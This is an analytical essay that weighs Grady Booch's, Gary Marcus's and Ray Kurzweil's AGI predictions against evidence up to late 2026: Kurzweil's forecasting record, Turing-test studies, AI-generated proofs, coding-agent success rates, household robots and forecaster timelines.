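Marcus said that AGI was "now mostly a matter of software". Booch answered that it is never just a matter of software, and gave three examples: Elon Musk's self-driving car, the US Air Force's software-heavy aircraft and the old systems that burden the American tax service. In each case the software has to work with something its programmers do not control, such as traffic or decades of tax law, and the programmers keep finding requirements nobody had written down.

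A classic essay on software engineering helps to explain why better tools do not make such projects easy. Brooks (1986), in *No Silver Bullet*, divided programming into essential and accidental tasks. (This is Frederick Brooks, the computer scientist, not the roboticist.) The essential task is to work out the complex conceptual structure of the software. The accidental tasks are to express that structure in a programming language and make it run on a real machine. If accidental tasks take up a share *a* of all effort, then removing them completely makes programmers more productive by a factor of

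1 / (1 − *a*)

The gain is twofold if the share is one half, and tenfold only if the share is nine tenths. Brooks therefore expected no single invention to bring a tenfold improvement within a decade. Booch did not cite the essay to Marcus, but he had used Brooks's idea of essential complexity in 2010, and it fits his view of AGI because faster chips do not solve the problem of how a mind should fit together.

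Brooks's limit holds only while people do the essential work, and Kurzweil and Good expect machines to take over design as well. Booch's examples are also less discouraging than he suggests. By 2023 Waymo, a sister company of Google, had been offering driverless rides to the public in Phoenix for more than two years. Musk's cars were badly late, but delays of several years are common in large software projects and do not imply a delay of generations.

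### Are Booch and Kurzweil forecasting the same thing?

Marcus suspected that part of the disagreement was about words. He asked whether Booch meant that AGI had to be sentient, and objected that sentience has no clear criteria and isn't necessary for AGI. He wanted intelligence that was flexible, general, and about as resourceful and reliable as a human's, so he would count the *Star Trek* computer whether or not it felt anything.

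Booch did not answer the question directly. He said he avoided the term AGI and preferred to speak of a spectrum of behaviours. But he also endorsed AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as "an agent’s ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent could meet that standard without any subjective experience.

The dispute with Kurzweil depends heavily on how AGI is defined. Kurzweil defines it as AI that can perform any cognitive task an educated human can. If such a system arrived in 2029 with no inner life or sense of self, Kurzweil's forecast would be right, and Booch could still say that a synthetic mind was generations away. But Booch gave "a few generations" as his estimate for AGI, and later repeated that AGI would not happen anytime soon. If AI with general human ability arrives in the next few years, he will have been wrong about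 the timing, even if nobody can tell whether it is sentient.

Marcus also pressed Booch on how many key discoveries were missing and how long each would take. Booch called this "the right question" but gave no number. Marcus's seven discoveries at one a decade would take 70 years, but discoveries do not come at regular intervals. If they came at random at that average rate, the chance of making all seven within 75 years would be about 62%, and the chance of making them by the end of 2029 would be less than one in 100,000. If only three were missing and they came at random at an average of one a year, the chance of making them all by the end of 2029 would be 97%. The result depends heavily on the number and rate of discoveries, and nobody in 2023 knew which pair of numbers was closer to the truth.

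### The crane, the street and the kitchen

Booch said he would be impressed by an AI that could carry its video game skills into a completely different domain, such as controlling a crane in a shipyard, finding its way along a New York street to go shopping, or cooking a meal in a kitchen it had never seen. People could already teach an AI to play many kinds of video game, he said, but it could not transfer those skills in this way. Marcus made this the condition of their bet and said that when software could do it, "one of us will owe the other a pizza".

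Booch's test is harder than Kurzweil's in that shopping and cooking require a body, or at least control of a robot, while Kurzweil's definition covers only cognitive tasks. It is easier in that it does not demand every skill an educated person might have, and plenty of people with little education could pass it after some practice with the crane. The essential condition is that a single agent transfers what it knows, so three robots each trained for one of the jobs would not pass.

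The wager's terms are rather vague. The two men set no deadline, so they would have to agree on whether the agent had come early enough for Marcus to win. They also did not say how much training the agent could have for each job, or how well it had to cook.

Booch had already said he would be "delighted" to see his prediction fail completely. If it did, he promised Marcus an extra-large pizza with ham and pineapple, which they could share on the beach "as we watch the fall of civilization". But he did fear what would happen if a synthetic intelligence appeared within a single generation. In his 2017 talk he had told people not to fear superintelligence, and here he worried more about human institutions. He thought a very large company would probably own such a mind, and he asked what power ordinary people would then have, whether people would treat the new minds as slaves, and how much the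 gap between rich and poor would widen.

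## How do both men's claims stand in December 2026?

Kurzweil's predictions for 2029 and 2045 are still unresolved. But people have checked the predictions for 2009 and 2019 in his 1999 book, which also gave the 2029 date.

### Kurzweil's earlier predictions

Kurzweil graded the 2009 list himself in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010). Of 147 predictions, he judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct (they came true within a year or two), 17 partly correct and three wrong. The first two groups total 127, or 86%, which is the figure his admirers usually quote.

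Stuart Armstrong, who had earlier collected AI forecasts with Kaj Sotala, split Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate them on a scale from true to false. *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) reported that the ratings were divided roughly evenly between right and wrong, which Armstrong thought was pretty good for ten-year predictions. He repeated the exercise in *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), with 34 volunteers and 105 statements, and more than half of the ratings were outright "false".

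The two men's scores for 2009 differ partly because Kurzweil was grading his own predictions, and partly because many of those predictions were about what most people would do. A judge who only requires that the technology existed will give much higher scores than one who requires that most people used it. For example, Kurzweil predicted in the book that people in 2009 would create most of their text by dictating to a computer. Dictation software worked tolerably well by then, but nearly everyone still typed.

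The counts also treat related predictions as separate. Kurzweil expected virtual reality to be part of everyday life by 2019, with three-dimensional phone calls and displays in glasses and contact lenses, so one mistake made many of his predictions wrong. Fewer such misses would have improved his score without making him a much better forecaster.

His hardware forecast, which matters more for AGI, also ran late. He had expected $1,000 to buy about 10^16 calculations per second by 2020, but a graphics card at that price in 2019 performed about 10^14, and only in low-precision arithmetic. That roughly hundredfold shortfall is small by the standards of his charts.

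Overall, Kurzweil has been better at predicting what will be possible than when people will use it, and his twenty-year predictions did worse than his ten-year ones. He made the 2029 prediction thirty years ahead. This record is a reason to expect AGI somewhat later than he says, but it is weak evidence compared with what AI systems can now do.

### The bet with Mitch Kapor

Kurzweil also has a $10,000 bet that a computer will pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. He made it in 2002 with Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, and the winner's chosen charity will get the money.

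Under the terms, three judges each hold two-hour typed conversations with the computer and with each of three people. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four candidates by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank has to equal or beat that of at least two of the people.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a much shorter test in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Each judge chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the person 73% of the time when it was told to play a shy young person who knew internet slang, but only 36% of the time without that persona. They picked ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

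A rate of 50% would mean that judges could not tell the two apart, so with its persona GPT-4.5 seemed more human than the actual humans. If each of Kapor's judges independently had a 73% chance of being fooled, the computer would convince at least two of the three about 82% of the time:

0.73² × (3 − 2 × 0.73) ≈ 0.82

But a judge with two hours can ask for sustained reasoning, return to earlier answers and look for contradictions, so the 73% may not carry over to a test that long. The large effect of the persona also suggests that judges responded more to style than to intelligence. The study makes a win for Kurzweil look more likely but does not settle the bet, and AI has improved a great deal since. A win would still not prove that he was right about AGI.

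### Can language models form theories?

In February 2026 Booch made a more specific claim about current AI, telling Oxide and Friends that large language models are "architecturally incapable of abductive reasoning", which he defined as producing theories from data. He accepted that they can do induction (generalising from examples) and deduction (working out what follows from premises). The show's own notes list the same point, so this is not an error in the machine-made transcript.

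His example was a model trained on all scientific literature up to the mid-1800s. He said it would never have discovered cells and viruses, because they were outside its training data. Cells are a poor example, since Robert Hooke described them in 1665 and biologists had a general theory of them by 1839.

Viruses are a better choice, but a human who read only that literature would not have discovered them either, because the crucial data came later. In 1892 Dmitri Ivanovsky passed sap from diseased tobacco plants through a filter fine enough to stop bacteria, and found that the sap could still infect other plants. He suspected a bacterial toxin or very small bacteria. Martinus Beijerinck repeated the experiment in 1898 and concluded that the sap contained a new kind of infectious agent. A fair test of Booch's claim would be to give a model these results, but no later literature, and see whether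 it reached Beijerinck's explanation.

The most famous AI results of 2026 are mathematical proofs, and many of them answer questions people had already asked. The Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians proved with the help of AI in November, dates from 1859. That month AI also proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the 1970s. Lance Fortnow, in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), called it the year's most important result in computational complexity so far. Finding such proofs takes a great deal of invention, but the search began with a known statement to prove and involved no body of data to explain.

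Other results went against what experts expected. Many researchers thought the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how quickly the work grows with matrix size, was 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes an AI-generated proof that it is exactly 9/4. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two standard assumptions about which problems are hard, using a proof that an Anthropic model had produced. These results are still not theories drawn from data, but they undermine Booch's reason for his claim, because nobody could have found them by extrapolating from the views in the training literature.

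Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, had drawn a similar distinction at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January. He said that coming up with a question, theory or hypothesis was much harder than solving an existing conjecture, and that AI might need "one or two missing ingredients" to do it. Hassabis expected AI to close this gap, whereas Booch thought the design of language models made it permanent.

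A more direct test comes from biology. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London were studying how certain pieces of DNA that hitchhike on viruses had spread among many species of bacteria. They had found, but not yet published, that the DNA takes tails from different viruses, which lets it enter different hosts. They gave the question to Google's AI co-scientist, a group of agents built on a language model, and its top suggestion was the same explanation, as they report in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer crucial to bacterial evolution* (2025). The system had less to work out than this suggests, because the group had already reported in a 2023 paper that this DNA takes tails from viruses. Still, it formed a hypothesis to explain puzzling data a year before Booch said that language models could not.

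Medical diagnosis is also abductive in the ordinary sense, since a doctor looks for the explanation that best fits the symptoms. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) tested an AI system on very hard simulated cases in which it had to ask questions and order tests. The system was right 83% of the time, against 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials, but it was choosing among known diseases.

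Booch's claim is therefore too strong if abduction includes finding a good explanation for a particular set of facts. It holds up better if he means devising a theory that introduces a new kind of thing, as Beijerinck's did, because none of these results does that. He could also object that the co-scientist is a larger system built around a language model, but most of the AI that people now use for research is built that way, so a limit on the bare model would be little help in predicting when AGI will arrive.

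### The automation of software engineering

In early 2026, Booch also disagreed with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. The host of The Pragmatic Engineer told Booch that Amodei had said software engineering would be "automatable in 12 months". Booch replied that this was "utter bullshit" and that Amodei was "profoundly wrong".

Amodei had been more careful. In the same Davos conversation with Hassabis, he said "we might be six to 12 months away" from a model doing "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do from end to end. Counted from January 2026, that is July 2026 to January 2027. He also said he expected things to go faster than people imagine.

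Booch accepted that AI would speed up some of the work, but objected that coding tools mostly automate patterns that have been repeated hundreds of times, especially in web software, and don't handle the trade-offs engineers must make. He uses Claude himself and compares such models to an energetic intern who needs guidance. For critical work he keeps an "air gap" between the model and his production code, so he can review everything before it goes in. He expected some people to lose their jobs to automation, particularly those who run the pipelines that test and release software.

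The best evidence on Amodei's forecast comes from the AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks without human help. For tasks that take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) adds that for tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The rate also depended heavily on the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users, which is much closer to what most software engineers do.

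By October, the agents were completing less than half of these tasks alone. If the odds of success (successes divided by failures) kept growing at the same rate, they would complete about 57% of the shorter tasks and 48% of the longer ones by January. That might barely count as "most", but it is far from "all". The calculation also favors Amodei's claim, because researchers probably give agents the tasks they think agents can do. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI itself says humans are "still central to AI development".

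Google DeepMind's figures are less favourable to Amodei. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code in October, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

Amodei's forecast will probably fail if "end to end" means without people. Booch was right about that, and the need for human steering fits his account of engineering. But he was too dismissive of the pace of progress. Success rates on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months, and the tools are being used for research at an AI company, which goes beyond the routine web programming he thought they were limited to.

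Booch has given no public sign of changing his mind since February. In October he wrote the foreword to Shweta Vohra's *Dear Software & AI Architect*, which Leanpub (2026) describes as a guide to leadership, architecture and AI engineering. The book is about how architects should work with AI, not when AGI will come.

### Unfamiliar kitchens

None of these results bears on the test Booch set in 2023, in which a single agent would transfer its skills to a shipyard crane, a New York street and an unfamiliar kitchen. The relevant evidence for that test comes from robotics.

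Physical Intelligence worked on part of the kitchen problem in *π0.5* (2025). Its researchers trained a robot control model on images and text from the web and on data from many places, including about a hundred homes. They then had the robots tidy homes that were not in the training data. The robots could put dishes in a sink, wipe up spills and make a bed, although they made mistakes.

The robots did transfer their skills to unfamiliar rooms, only two years after Booch set the test. But clearing away dishes is much easier than cooking a meal, and the model had been trained on household chores, so the robots met only a small part of his condition.

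### Is AGI likely by 2029?

Robots matter less for Kurzweil's prediction, and the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) is a better guide. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, at least as well as a professional. The best agent did so on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for the company's new model and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

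That is a very large rise, although the best model still falls short on nearly three projects in five. A model could satisfy Kurzweil's definition without reaching 100%, since most educated people could not produce professional animation or architectural drawings either. But a freelance project comes with a brief and an end point, while many jobs require people to work out what needs doing and to keep learning for months.

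In the 2023 exchange that Marcus published as *AGI will not happen in your lifetime*, Booch said it would be a "momentous shift" when an AI could recognise that it did not know how to do something, work out how, and keep trying until it got a reasonable result. Agents that complete a third of OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided must already do a good deal of this, at least on a computer. Booch expected this kind of progress within a few decades, and much of it took less than four years.

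Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research are growing quickly and getting harder to measure. People who disagree about Kurzweil's 2029 prediction will therefore have fewer clear test results to argue from.

Forecasters still differ widely:

| Forecaster | What they expect | When |
|---|---|---|
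| AI Futures Project | AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis | AI with all human cognitive capabilities | 50% chance by the end of the decade |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

The first row comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), which relies mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. Its authors also wrote the AI 2027 scenario. Hassabis gave his odds in 2025 and said in Davos that he was "still on the same kind of timeline". Erdil, an AI researcher, spoke in Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026).

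These forecasts cover different milestones. Beating top experts at nearly everything is harder than matching an educated person, so the AI Futures Project's odds for Kurzweil's AGI should be even higher. Full automation is also harder, so someone could accept Erdil's date and still expect Kurzweil to be right about 2029. Marcus said in 2024 that he stood by his prediction that AGI would not arrive by 2029.

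Kurzweil's date looked extreme for most of the time he has held it, but it is now close to the middle of this small group. Booch's estimate of "a few generations" is far outside it, since even 2040 is only seventeen years, less than one generation, after he made it. The group is not a random sample of experts, and the poor record of earlier AI forecasts is a reason not to trust any of these dates very far. Unlike Simon and Minsky, though, today's forecasters can test systems that do a large share of skilled work.

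### Is a singularity any closer?

AGI by 2029 would not prove Kurzweil right about 2045. His 2045 prediction depends on AI making technology advance faster and faster, and the evidence on this is much more mixed.

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. Decrypt says that the company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and that the company attributed its newest model's above-trend score to more computing power and investment. A month later, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, as a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Both statements can be true if AI's help kept progress steady while the problems got harder. The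 October figures deserve more weight than a remark in an interview, and they show that AI is contributing to progress but not yet accelerating it.

Even the optimists see limits on this loop. Amodei said in Davos that AI cannot speed up every part of it, citing chip manufacturing and the time needed to train a model. Hassabis pointed out that researchers can check code and mathematics quickly but may need a slow experiment to test a new chemical compound. The dramatic results in mathematics may therefore be a poor guide to how fast the rest of science and technology will move.

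If the loop takes off, Kurzweil's date could be too late. Erdil, the most cautious forecaster in the table, gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI better than any human expert. That would be a singularity in Vinge's sense, some sixteen years ahead of Kurzweil's schedule. Kurzweil's version also requires people to merge with machines and become vastly more intelligent. An AI that proves theorems or completes freelance projects is no evidence of that.
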